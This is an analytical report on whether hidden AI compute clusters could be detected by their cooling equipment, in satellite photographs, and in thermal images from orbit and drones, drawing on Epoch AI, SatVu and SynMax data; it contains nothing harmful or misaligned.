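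It is less clear how many operators will run their coolant that hot. Motivair, a cooling supplier, says operators prefer lower temperatures because of reliability and their contracts with customers. Warmer chips also leak more current, which raises energy use. In the measurements that Zhang and colleagues used, from a GPU server training a model, power rose by about 0.28% per degree, so going from 30°C to 45°C would add roughly 4% to the server's consumption. For sites with cooling towers, they calculate that total energy use is lowest at 31°C in Hong Kong and 21°C in San Francisco. Rubin may behave differently, since the measurements come from earlier hardware.

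Commercial operators therefore have good reasons to keep their chillers, at least as a backup. Nvidia's director of data centre cooling expects its reference design to need them for perhaps 1% of the year in some climates. A violator might accept more risk and a slightly higher electricity bill in return for simpler outdoor equipment, so commercial practice is a poor guide to what a covert cluster would look like.

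### What changes for an observer

A site gives off almost as much heat without chillers as with them, so measuring its total heat would be a poor way to tell whether it has them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a well-designed liquid-cooled site uses between 1.07 and 1.19 times its IT power, depending mainly on climate and coolant temperature. Going from the worst case to the best would cut the heat leaving the site by only about 10%, or from 8.8 MW to 7.9 MW for the 7.4 MW cluster.

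Low water use is weak evidence that a building has no cluster, though high use is still a reason to look more closely. A site with dry coolers fills its cooling loop once and needs almost no water after that. A site with evaporative cooling can also use very little if it sprays only in hot weather. Zhang and colleagues found median water use of 1.21 litres per kilowatt-hour when towers sprayed at any temperature above freezing, 0.37 litres when they sprayed only above 20°C, and 0.03 litres when they sprayed only above 30°C.

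The change in outdoor machinery undermines Koopmanschap and Barten's argument that cooling towers beside a small building could reveal 10,000 H100-equivalents. They note that towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. Vera Rubin racks with the computing capacity of 10,000 H100s draw about 2.9 MW, and their warm coolant removes the main technical reason for towers.

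One or two of Trane's largest chillers could remove 2.9 MW of heat, as could about three dry coolers if each removes 1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten describe air-cooled chillers as ordinary equipment on hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-sized offices. In the US survey they use, central chillers serve only 3% of commercial buildings, but those buildings contain 19% of the floor space, so chillers are fairly common on the larger buildings where a cautious owner might put a cluster. None of these sources gives a similar figure for dry coolers, which might be rarer and therefore more distinctive, but they look much like air-cooled chillers from above. Even Epoch AI, whose analysts routinely study overhead images, once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

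The cooling equipment is still large compared with the racks. Three dry coolers would cover about 90 square metres, while the 16 Vera Rubin racks they serve take up 20 square metres, including aisles. For the GB200 version, three or four of Trane's largest chillers would cover 150 to 210 square metres, compared with 70 for the compute racks. These ratios support the claim that the cooling equipment is conspicuous, unless the owner puts the cluster in a larger building.

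Larger clusters need so much cooling equipment that their equipment yards are hard to mistake for a hotel's, whether or not any of the equipment evaporates water. With Vera Rubin, 100,000 H100-equivalents release about 28 MW of heat, which takes 10 to 13 of the largest Trane chillers or nearly 30 container-sized dry coolers to remove. With GB200, they release 66 to 74 MW, which takes 22 to 33 chillers.

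Sparse racks with the same load would need about as much machinery as dense ones, and air-cooled data centres also commonly use chillers to cool the air they blow through the servers. However, density seems to affect whether a site needs visible outdoor machinery at all. Amazon's standard data centres can house tens of thousands of its own AI chips with no obvious fans outside, and Epoch AI expects that design to become less workable as power density rises.

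Warmer coolant could also help an observer slightly. A radiator holding liquid at 55°C may stand out more to an infrared sensor than a cooler one releasing the same heat. Dry coolers also have to move a lot of air, so their fans remain visible. However, warmer coolant allows a smaller radiator. An engineer quoted by Haddon estimated that raising the limit by 10°C, to 45°C, could cut spending on heat rejection equipment by a third in moderate climates such as northern Virginia's.

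A lack of fans doesn't rule out a cluster, because some operators don't release their heat into the air on site. Once the heat is in a liquid, an operator can pipe it to a river, a lake, the sea or a heating network, as Nautilus' *NVIDIA's Rubin Platform Accelerates the Shift to Higher-Temperature Liquid Cooling* and Zhang and colleagues note. Warmer coolant makes the heat more useful for buildings and industry. The operator must still remove the same amount of heat, which often involves other people. Epoch AI points out that hot water can harm river wildlife and that US law regulates its discharge. A heating network has customers who receive the heat.

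### Whether liquid cooling is a dependable sign

Liquid cooling is not a dependable sign of an AI cluster. Although it is becoming more common at AI clusters, too many modern ones still lack it, and it is not rare at other facilities.

Buyers can still get recent AI hardware that needs only air cooling. NVIDIA (2025) lists an air-cooled chassis for its DGX B300, a server with eight Blackwell Ultra accelerators, and Supermicro (2026) markets air-cooled systems with the same accelerators. According to NVIDIA, the DGX B300 uses 14.5 kW and moves 1,350 to 1,500 cubic feet of air per minute (about 0.64 to 0.71 cubic metres per second) with its fans at 70%. The heat formula gives a 17 to 19°C rise in air temperature through the server. The server accepts air at 10 to 30°C, which an ordinary computer room can supply.

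Air cooling takes more space than liquid cooling but about the same power. If the accelerators run as fast as those in a liquid-cooled GB300 NVL72 rack, about 500 air-cooled servers with eight accelerators each provide 10,000 H100-equivalents. At four to a rack, these servers fill about 124 racks and draw about 7.2 MW, compared with 55 racks and 7.4 MW for the NVL72. Supermicro's *Data Center Building Block Solutions* (2025) shows a similar difference in space within a single product line, where the air-cooled eight-accelerator B300 server takes up eight units of rack height and the liquid-cooled version takes up four. A buyer who chooses air cooling also gives up the NVL72's fast links among 72 accelerators.

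Avoiding liquid cooling may not be possible with newer chips. Parker describes the whole Rubin generation as liquid-cooled and says that every operator building for it is switching to liquid cooling. A violator who wanted to avoid this possible signature would then have to stay with Blackwell, which needs about two and a half times as much power as Vera Rubin for the same 8-bit capacity and would therefore give off considerably more heat.

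A liquid-cooled rack doesn't have to connect to a building's water. For sites without a cooling tower or water supply, Supermicro offers liquid-to-air units for its GB200 NVL72 rack, with capacities of 180 and 240 kW. The unit passes hot coolant from the rack through a radiator and blows the heat into the room. An inspector therefore could not rule out NVL72 racks because a building had no cooling water.

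The room's air conditioning then has to remove that heat. For one 130 kW rack, the unit and the air conditioning must move about 7 cubic metres of air per second if the air warms by 15°C. That is manageable for a rack or two. Koopmanschap and Barten find that a 100 kW facility can use packaged air conditioners of a kind found on 43% of US commercial buildings. A building with 55 racks would need more than 7 MW of air conditioning, and so would again need the outdoor machinery. Liquid-to-air units therefore make the sign unreliable for very small clusters, but they matter less as the cluster grows.

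A hall with water running to every rack may contain no liquid-cooled chips, because the water may supply rear-door heat exchangers. These are water-filled radiators that fit on the back of a rack and absorb heat from air-cooled servers. Supermicro sells models that absorb up to 80 kW.

Liquid cooling also does not distinguish AI from other computing. IBM cooled mainframes with water in the 1960s. In 2012 it announced a supercomputer for the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany that could run on water at up to 45°C, the same limit as Rubin's, and the centre heated its buildings with the waste heat. Supermicro now sells liquid-cooled servers for scientific computing and cold plates for ordinary Intel and AMD processors. Outside computing, hospitals use chilled water for scanners, and factories use it for lasers and moulding machines, so even a large chiller beside a building with no obvious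 need for air conditioning could have an innocent explanation.

Inside the building, cold plates, manifolds and a row of coolant distribution units (CDUs) indicate dense computing, and the makers' labels may show which kind. From outside, an observer sees only chillers, cooling towers or dry coolers, which air-cooled servers can also need. Purchase records for the cooling parts could reveal more than the outdoor equipment does, because a CDU has far fewer uses than a chiller.

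## What satellite photographs of cooling equipment have shown

Satellites can photograph the machinery that cools a data centre's racks, but not the racks themselves. Most of the public evidence on how much these photographs reveal comes from Epoch AI, which uses satellite images, permits and company documents to estimate the power and computing capacity of large AI data centres. Its estimates are fairly good for big sites its analysts already know about. Finding unknown sites is a different problem, and the little evidence on sites below 10 MW is discouraging.

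### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI looks for three features that together set an AI data centre apart from a warehouse or factory. The cooling units are boxes with fans on top, either around the building or on its roof. The backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row alongside. In the United States, the substation that connects the site to the grid usually looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables. In China it is often indoors, with only the cables visible.

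Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 metres across, small enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Analysts need commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less to count fans. Trane's largest chiller is 17 metres long, so it would span less than two pixels in a Sentinel-2 image and about 57 in a 30-centimetre one.

Analysts identify the type of cooler, count the units, and measure the fans and the space each unit takes up. A statistical model, which Epoch fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, turns these measurements into a cooling capacity per unit. The remaining step is:

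IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a record of a large site in Memphis, Tennessee, lists 121 air-cooled chillers in September 2025 and estimates that they could support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each.

In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the Epoch researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain says the team focuses on cooling because it is a good clue to power use. From power, the team can work out computing capacity and cost. The method's main purpose is to measure data centres, though it gets attention as a way of finding them.

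Estimating power by counting coolers has an advantage over methods based on floor area: it doesn't depend on rack density, because the calculation starts from the heat a site can release. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) covers 403 very large sites, checked against aerial and satellite images. Its researchers found that a data centre's power capacity is closely correlated with its floor area, and used machine learning to fill in missing power figures. Denser racks weaken that correlation. A hall of GB200 racks uses more than twice as much power per square metre as a hall of H100 servers, so a model trained on older buildings would underestimate its power use.

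### How close the estimates come

Epoch AI calculates that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If the estimate is 100 MW, the true figure is probably between 71 and 140 MW. When analysts could compare the model's results with another figure, such as a known number of chips, the results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch tuned the model using this reference data, so it may do somewhat worse on a new site.

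The closest match is at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. Analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and used the model to estimate their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document lists the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry's standard conversion is about 4.4 kW of heat removed for every three gallons per minute, so the capacity in the permit is equivalent to about 212 MW.

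This match confirms the estimate of cooling capacity, but not an estimate of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each of the site's three finished buildings at 79 MW of IT power, less than 40% of the 210.5 MW the towers could handle. The rest may be spare capacity for hot days and breakdowns. Dividing 210.5 MW by an overhead of 1.2 would give 175 MW, more than double Epoch's figure.

Other evidence can narrow the range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of each building's power, based on company reports, chip numbers and cooling equipment. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. A covert site would offer fewer such cross-checks.

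Mistaking one type of cooler for another can cause much larger errors. When Epoch's analysts applied their cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got an estimate of 1.5 GW. They later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers, which release much less heat than towers of similar size. The analysts could tell something was wrong because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building that size. That check will become less reliable as racks get denser and more power fits into the same building. Analysts will also have more chances to make the mistake if operators replace towers with dry coolers.

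The cooling model doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside. Epoch's analysts can still recognise them, because Amazon repeats the design. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land and found buildings like those at an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. If an owner had only one secret building, the analysts would have nothing to compare it with.

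### Checking announcements against photographs

A site can't run for long at more power than it can cool, so its installed cooling limits how much hardware the owner can run. In January 2026, Elon Musk promoted Colossus 2, built by his company xAI, as a gigawatt facility with 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Epoch replied that the site didn't have enough cooling to run that many at full power, even in winter. The Tom's Hardware article *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* put the installed cooling at 350 MW.

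Epoch AI lists the site at 239 MW of IT power for 13 January 2026, when one array of dry coolers was almost complete and two more seemed to be under construction. IT power rose to 490 MW in April and 946 MW in June as more cooling equipment appeared. By late November, Epoch AI listed the site at 1,246 MW, the most of any AI data centre it knew of.

The owner's stock market filing provides a partial check. According to the filing, the first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 processors and about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch takes this to mean the power of the servers alone and adds 14% for supporting equipment, which gives 239 MW. For June, the filing's figures give 946 MW, while the cooling equipment alone suggested about 850 MW, roughly 10% less.

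Musk had overstated what was running, whereas a violator would understate it. An inspector who saw far more cooling than a declared cluster needed would have reason to ask questions. However, Google's cooling towers in Omaha have more than twice the capacity needed for the building's estimated IT power, and nobody has suggested that Google is hiding anything there.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* makes similar comparisons at two sites. The Federation is a US research organisation that has also published guidance on studying nuclear facilities from satellite images. The first site is a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image taken the day before the announcement, at 10-metre resolution, shows the outline of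 the site and disturbed soil.

Later announcements were premature. Khazna reported on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that the builders hadn't finished laying the foundations. The steel was still nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for its initial phase.

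Images taken during construction might also show rack density directly. The Federation suggests that before the roof goes on, the layout of the foundations could show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install, but it didn't test this at Ajman. A violator could avoid having the construction photographed by moving into an existing building.

xAI did use an existing building for Colossus 1, the Federation's other case, also in Memphis. It converted a former Electrolux building in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The building itself might not have stood out, but the equipment around it did. The Federation's analyst identified three substations, rows of gas turbines and backup generators, and both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. One substation was about the same size as another that the local utility had described as 150 MW, so the analyst inferred a similar capacity,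 and the utility's later announcement of another 150 MW roughly confirmed it. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, at 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

Photographs also showed apparent rule-breaking at Colossus 1. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but pictures taken from a chartered aircraft in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. The Federation of American Scientists argues that satellites could also have made the original count. But the site's location was already known, and a permit specified how many turbines there should be.

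### What the photographs leave out

Scher and Thiergart consider it unlikely that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Epoch AI's experience with Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio supports this view. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch removed five conventional data centres and a tent-like building from its estimate for the site in April 2026, after an industry expert explained that they didn't hold the AI hardware Epoch had assumed. Epoch had made that assumption even though it had images of the buildings and knew exactly where they were. The correction reduced the site's expected final capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

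Photographs also do not always show whether a finished building is running. In the same month, Epoch moved its date for when Stargate Abilene would reach 600 MW from 1 April to late May, because a post by Oracle, which runs the site, implied that only 200 MW was operating.

Even a good estimate of power leaves computing capacity uncertain. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from the owner's known purchases and the date the site opened. According to its *AI data centers updates*, in November 2026 Epoch cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents because it had changed its assumptions about which chips were inside. Its estimate of the site's power hardly changed, going from 199 to 197 MW.

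The two Memphis sites show that computing capacity per megawatt depends on the chips. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1, which opened with H100s and later added H200s, at 276,000 H100-equivalents and 340 MW of IT power. The first cluster at Colossus 2, with GB200s, had almost the same computing capacity, 278,000 H100-equivalents, on 239 MW. Anyone judging by cooling equipment alone would think the newer cluster was about 30% smaller, because its more efficient chips use less power.

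### Missing sites and hidden sites

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) covered 13 sites in the United States, with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By late November 2026, Epoch AI covered 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW. It estimates that it covers 46% of the AI computing capacity in operation worldwide as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

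Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024 and began with the United States, so the other 54% should not be treated as hidden. It acknowledges that many data centres below 100 MW could together make up a significant share of the total. Coverage roughly tripled in 13 months largely because analysts looked at more places, including several in China, though the opening of new giant sites also contributed. A company that rents a few megawatts in an ordinary data centre and doesn't publicise it would be missing from the list even if it hadn't tried to hide.

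One such cluster belongs to xAI and is in a shared building in Atlanta. Globaïa's *Datacenter buildout*, which reproduces Epoch's data, puts it at 11,470 H100-equivalents and about 17 MW. Because other tenants use the same cooling system, analysts can't tell from the equipment outside how much of it serves xAI. The chip count comes from documents that xAI submitted to a local development authority and that Business Insider reported on. Images from August 2025 and July 2026 show no significant change to the building. A violator could also hide a cluster of this size in a shared building if the landlord kept quiet and no documents became public.

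Epoch's coverage is also a poor measure of how well satellites can search for data centres, because its analysts usually learn about sites from company announcements, news, social media and existing databases. They then use images to pin down the location and study the equipment. Sometimes they find one site while looking for another, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft buildings near Meta's Prometheus. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centres from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic.

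For a government, examining every building in the images would be harder than buying them, and would need automation. The Federation puts commercial prices at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, one set of images of a country the size of Germany would cost a little over $5 million.

Automated recognition is at an early stage. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven image-recognition models on satellite images of infrastructure, each 600 metres across with 10-metre pixels. The best model scored 77.6% on data centres, a measure that combines the share of data centres it recognised with the share of its "data centre" labels that were correct. No model scored above 39% on either of the two main types of substation, which look nearly identical at that resolution.

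The test was easier than a real search because every image was centred on a known piece of infrastructure, and the model only had to classify it as an airport, a power plant, a data centre or something else on the list. A real search would involve picking out data centres from thousands of ordinary warehouses and factories. Sharper images would help, since a 10-metre pixel is too coarse to show individual chillers, but false alarms would remain a problem. If a model wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false leads.

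### How small a site can be

The most direct evidence on how size affects detection comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four sites below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

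Four sites is a very small sample, and none was between 3.2 and 10 MW. The results would look the same if the classifier's real limit were 4 MW or 9 MW, so 10 MW is more a round number than a measured boundary. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this one analysis, and that smaller sites might be found with more effort or with an intelligence agency's better tools.

They also give a physical reason to expect detection to get harder at around that size. They work out what cooling equipment sites of three sizes would need and use a US government survey to see how common that equipment is on other buildings.

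| H100-equivalents | Power they assume | Likely cooling equipment | Presence on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m² and 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | central chillers in 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 100 kW | packaged air conditioners | 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

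At the largest of these sizes, the cooling towers would form tall arrays on the ground, unlike the small rooftop units on some commercial buildings. Manufacturers' standard designs for 1,000 H100-equivalents have no towers. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary outdoor condensers.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can detect unconcealed clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but not clusters of 1,000. If the owner tries to hide the site, they expect satellites to be only partly effective at 100,000 and to fail at 10,000. These are judgements, since nobody has published a test against deliberately concealed clusters.

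### The same analysis with newer hardware

Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion of 10 MW to 10,000 H100-equivalents is too low for the hardware now on sale. At 120 to 130 kW per rack, 10 MW can run 77 to 83 GB200 racks, which hold roughly 14,000 to 15,000 H100-equivalents. The same power would run about 7,800 H100s in DGX servers. The first cluster at Colossus 2 has about 13,200 H100-equivalents per 10 MW of server power, slightly below the GB200 figure, or 11,600 if power for supporting equipment is included.

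Cooling and electrical losses reduce these figures further. The next table allows 14% for supporting equipment and assumes a peak site demand of 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power, as described earlier.

| | Total site power for 10,000 H100-equivalents | Capacity of a site drawing 10 MW in total |
|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 | 17–20 MW | 5,000–6,000 H100-equivalents |
| GB200 NVL72 | 9–12 MW | 8,000–11,000 |
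| Vera Rubin NVL72 | about 4–4.6 MW | 22,000–26,000 |

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents built from H100s is well within the range where Clymer's classifier found every site. Built from GB200s, it is close to 10 MW, and built from Vera Rubin chips, it is only a little larger than the biggest site the classifier missed.

Warm coolant also removes the main reason for the cooling towers that Koopmanschap and Barten expect at 10,000 H100-equivalents. Even Colossus 2, at more than a gigawatt, uses air-cooled chillers and dry coolers instead. Its dry coolers are easy to see because there are enormous arrays of them, but a site releasing 10 MW of heat would need only about six chillers of the size Epoch estimated at Colossus 2, or ten container-sized dry coolers. A 4 MW site would need two or three chillers, few enough to look ordinary.

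How much this matters depends on an agreement's limit. Aguirre's proposal would prohibit clusters above about 50,000 H100-equivalents. Even in Vera Rubin racks, a cluster that size would draw around 19 to 23 MW in total, so satellites would have a reasonable chance of spotting it if it were on one site and the owner hadn't disguised the cooling. Miotti and colleagues would set the limit at about 5,000. In H100 servers, a cluster at that limit would draw 9 to 10 MW, close to the smallest size that anyone has shown satellites can detect. In Vera Rubin racks it would draw little more than 2 MW, less than the 3.2 MW site that Clymer's classifier missed.

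## Heat and exhaust gas measured from orbit and from drones

Ordinary satellite photographs can show that a building has cooling equipment, but often not whether the equipment is running. Thermal images can show this, at least at large sites analysts already know about. There is much less evidence that anyone could use heat to find an unknown cluster.

### What a thermal sensor measures

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and the amount rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a surface at 55°C emits about 37% more than one at 30°C. Detectors on a satellite turn this radiation into an electrical signal (eoPortal, *Thermal imaging*), and software converts the signal into a temperature.

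A satellite's thermal sensor measures the temperature of whatever surface faces it, such as a roof, a lawn or the top of a chiller. Thermal radiation doesn't pass through roofs, so a hall full of racks may look the same as an insulated warehouse. The hot air leaving the coolers is also hard to detect, because these sensors use wavelengths at which air is nearly transparent. They mainly detect the fans, grilles and coils that the hot air and liquid have warmed.

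Very little of a cluster's heat leaves as radiation. A dry cooler that releases 1 MW covers perhaps 30 square metres. If its top is at 40°C and the ground around it is at 25°C, it radiates about 3 kW more than the same area of ground, or 0.3% of the heat it releases. Moving air carries away nearly all the rest. A thermal image therefore shows how warm a cooler is but not how much heat it releases, because the same megawatt warms the air half as much if the fans push twice as much air through the cooler.

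Weather and time of day also affect thermal readings. Clouds block the view, and *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026), which describes a dataset for studying hot cities, notes that cloudy pixels read cooler than the ground beneath them. Shade, wind and evaporation from plants also change surface temperatures. On a sunny day, roofs and tarmac can be far hotter than grass, which makes a warm cooling unit harder to pick out. These surfaces cool at night while a cluster keeps releasing heat, so night is the better time to look.

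### How a large pixel hides a small cooler

The best-known free source of thermal images is Landsat, a series of US government satellites. Its thermal sensor has a resolution of 100 metres, although the US Geological Survey distributes the data on a 30-metre grid, according to *HeatCast* (2026). The finer grid doesn't add detail. SatVu, a British company, takes thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, so one 100-metre Landsat pixel covers as much ground as about 800 of SatVu's.

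Each pixel records an average over the ground it covers. The effect of a small hot object is roughly:

rise in pixel temperature = share of the pixel the object covers × how much warmer it is than its surroundings

The three container-sized dry coolers that serve 10,000 H100-equivalents in Vera Rubin racks cover 90 square metres, or 0.9% of a Landsat pixel. *Turning down the heat from data centers* (ASU News, 2026) reports that Arizona State University researchers found the air leaving data centre coolers was 8 to 14°C warmer than the air around them. If the tops of the three coolers were 15°C warmer than their surroundings, a slightly generous assumption, they would warm the pixel by 0.14°C.

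The table compares this with a sunlit roof of 900 square metres that is 20°C warmer than grass. It includes MODIS, a NASA instrument with even coarser pixels, using data sharpened to 500 metres during processing.

| | Pixel width | Rise from the coolers (90 m²) | Rise from the roof (900 m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SatVu | 3.5 m | up to 15°C | up to 20°C |
| Landsat | 100 m | 0.14°C | 1.8°C |
| MODIS, sharpened | 500 m | 0.005°C | 0.07°C |

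The roof affects a Landsat image 13 times as much as the coolers do, which makes a data centre hard to distinguish from a warehouse. SatVu's pixels are just small enough to separate the coolers from the roof. A single container-sized cooler is 2.45 metres wide, narrower than a pixel, so it would usually share its pixels with the ground beside it.

Larger clusters produce a stronger thermal signal. A Vera Rubin cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s would need nearly 30 such coolers. If they all stood inside a single Landsat pixel, they would warm it by about 1.3°C, which is still less than the effect of the roof.

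### Waste heat or new roofs?

A widely reported study appeared to show that satellites can detect the heat of data centres many kilometres from the sites. Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues (*The data heat island effect*, 2026) used the 500-metre MODIS data to follow surface temperatures at data centres around the world from 2004 to 2024. They kept only the 8,472 sites outside dense cities, to avoid heat from other activities. They compared the temperature around the date each site opened with its average over the preceding years.

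Marinoni and colleagues found that temperatures rose by an average of 2.07°C when data centres opened, with a range from 0.3 to 9.1°C. The average rise was still 1°C as far as 4.5 km away, and there was some effect up to 10 km. They treat heat from the computers as the cause. However, they didn't compare the data centres with warehouses or other new buildings, so they can't separate waste heat from the effect of replacing fields with roofs and car parks.

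Andy Masley, an independent science writer, showed how much a change in land cover could raise the temperature measured from orbit. A 500-metre pixel covers 250,000 square metres. If a tenth of it changes from grass to roofs and paving that are 20°C warmer, the pixel's average temperature rises by 2°C, even if no servers are running.

Masley also calculated whether waste heat could be responsible. The study found a rise of about 1.5°C within 1.6 km, an area of 8 million square metres. If a 100 MW data centre put all its heat into that ground, each square metre would receive 12.5 watts. Keeping the ground 1.5°C warmer would take at least 15 watts per square metre, because warmer ground loses heat faster. But most of the heat rises or blows away. Masley guesses that 2 to 5% reaches the ground, enough to warm it by 0.02 to 0.05°C.

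Even that overstates the effect of the sites in the study. In *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, an Uptime Institute analysis, Judge (2026) says that most of the sites were ordinary data centres of around 10 to 20 MW, built before the AI boom, and attributes the rise to roofs and car parks.

If construction caused the warming, the temperature should rise over many months, but it jumps at the opening date. Masley admits to having no good explanation for this and suspects that the recorded opening dates are unreliable. The jump doesn't fit waste heat either, since operators usually fill a data centre with servers gradually. The critics have the better case, and the study is not evidence that satellites can find clusters by their heat.

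A smaller investigation in Uruguay did compare a data centre with other buildings. The journalism outlet Amenaza Roboto used 25 years of Landsat data to study a 12 MW data centre in the town of Pando, and the Pulitzer Center published the work. The reporters compared the years before construction, 2000 to 2013, with 2017 to 2025, when the site was running. They also tracked two nearby industrial buildings without servers or industrial cooling, a postal depot and a textile warehouse. Their statistical model adjusted for vegetation and built-up land.

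The site warmed by 2.1°C relative to its surroundings, almost the same as the global average in the MODIS study. About 0.2°C of this was a background trend. In the model, 83% of the remaining 1.9°C came from replacing vegetation with buildings and paving, and 17%, or 0.32°C, came from running the data centre. One of the data centre's four server rooms was empty when the reporters visited.

Temperature stayed almost level for the first 150 metres from the data centre, but fell steadily with distance from the two warehouses. This difference supports the idea that some of the warming came from the data centre's cooling equipment.

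The figure of 0.32°C is less certain than it looks. Amenaza Roboto puts the probability of a chance result at less than one in a billion, based on 32,861 temperature readings. But if those readings are cells of the 30-metre grid, about eleven of them come from each original 100-metre pixel, so they aren't independent. With only one data centre and two comparison buildings, a difference in roofing material could affect the result. The reporters also knew where the data centre was and when it opened. Someone searching a country would know neither, and would have to pick out a difference of a third of a degree among all the other new buildings.

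Measuring the air directly avoids the problem of hot roofs. The Arizona researchers drove cars with fast temperature sensors upwind and downwind of four data centres near Phoenix between June and October 2025. ASU News reports that the downwind air was 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer on average and up to 2.2°C warmer at times. They detected the effect up to about 500 metres away. An inspector could use the same method to check a suspicious building from public roads, but would have to get close, and the study did not test sites smaller than 36 MW.

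### Warm and cold coolers at known sites

High-resolution thermal images are more useful for telling whether a known site is running. In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. According to the company, the image shows heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and makes clear which parts of the site are active.

The image was about two years old when SatVu presented it as a near-real-time view. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that it came from HotSat-1, the company's first satellite. HotSat-1 launched in June 2023 and its camera failed that December, so the image almost certainly dates from 2023. SatVu didn't name the mine, but the Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* suggests it was the Riot Platforms facility at Rockdale,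 which uses 700 MW.

A site of that size is an easy target, with about 70 times the power of the 10 MW sites that are hard to find in photographs. SatVu didn't compare the image with the mine's electricity use, so readers can't check its judgement about which areas were active and which were dormant. Warm chillers also look the same at a bitcoin mine as at an AI cluster.

SatVu's second satellite, HotSat-2, launched on 30 March 2026. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* page, its orbit crosses the equator around noon, so it also crosses around midnight on the other side of the Earth. The first images, in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), show two oil refineries and a gas export plant, but no data centre. HotSat-2 photographed one of the refineries, in Cuba, on 25 April, two days before the government announced that the refinery was producing again. SatVu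 judged from a night image that the gas plant, in Australia, was running at half capacity.

The Cuban image is a good example of a satellite revealing activity before an official announcement. But refineries have furnaces and flares at hundreds of degrees, while the top of a dry cooler may be only 10 or 15°C warmer than the air, so the refinery images are weak evidence of how well HotSat-2 would detect a small cluster.

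SynMax, a US company that monitors energy and construction projects, has examined data centres from much closer, using drones. Its *Beyond the Visual* describes four finished buildings of 52 MW each on one campus in Red Oak, Texas. Only two were giving off heat, and an industry database still listed one of those two as under construction.

A database listed a 50 MW building at Vineland, New Jersey, as operational since October 2025. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports that when SynMax flew a drone over the building on 9 March 2026, the cooling units were in place but uniformly cold. An ordinary photograph would have shown a complete building with all its cooling equipment. SynMax concluded that the building had no power yet. That is probably right, though a few racks under test might not have warmed the coolers enough to notice.

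SynMax also surveyed the Stargate site in Abilene, where two 120 MW buildings hold GB200 NVL72 racks. Its *Vulcan Weekly Research* reports that every bank of coolers on both buildings was warm and that one of the ten gas generators had visible exhaust. Warm coolers show only that equipment inside is turning electricity into heat, so SynMax goes too far in calling these findings "definitive evidence of live AI workloads". SynMax knew the equipment was for AI because the site's developer had said so.

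The Abilene survey also shows how hard it can be to identify a cooler, even from a drone. SynMax describes the machines as dry coolers, but the developer, Crusoe, says the site releases its heat through air-cooled chillers.

Both companies sell these images, mainly to investors and traders who want to know when a site starts running. They also choose which examples to publish. SynMax charges $1,000 to visit a site of the customer's choice, so checking 1,000 suspicious buildings would cost about $1 million, which a government could easily afford. Getting permission to fly drones over another country's buildings would be harder.

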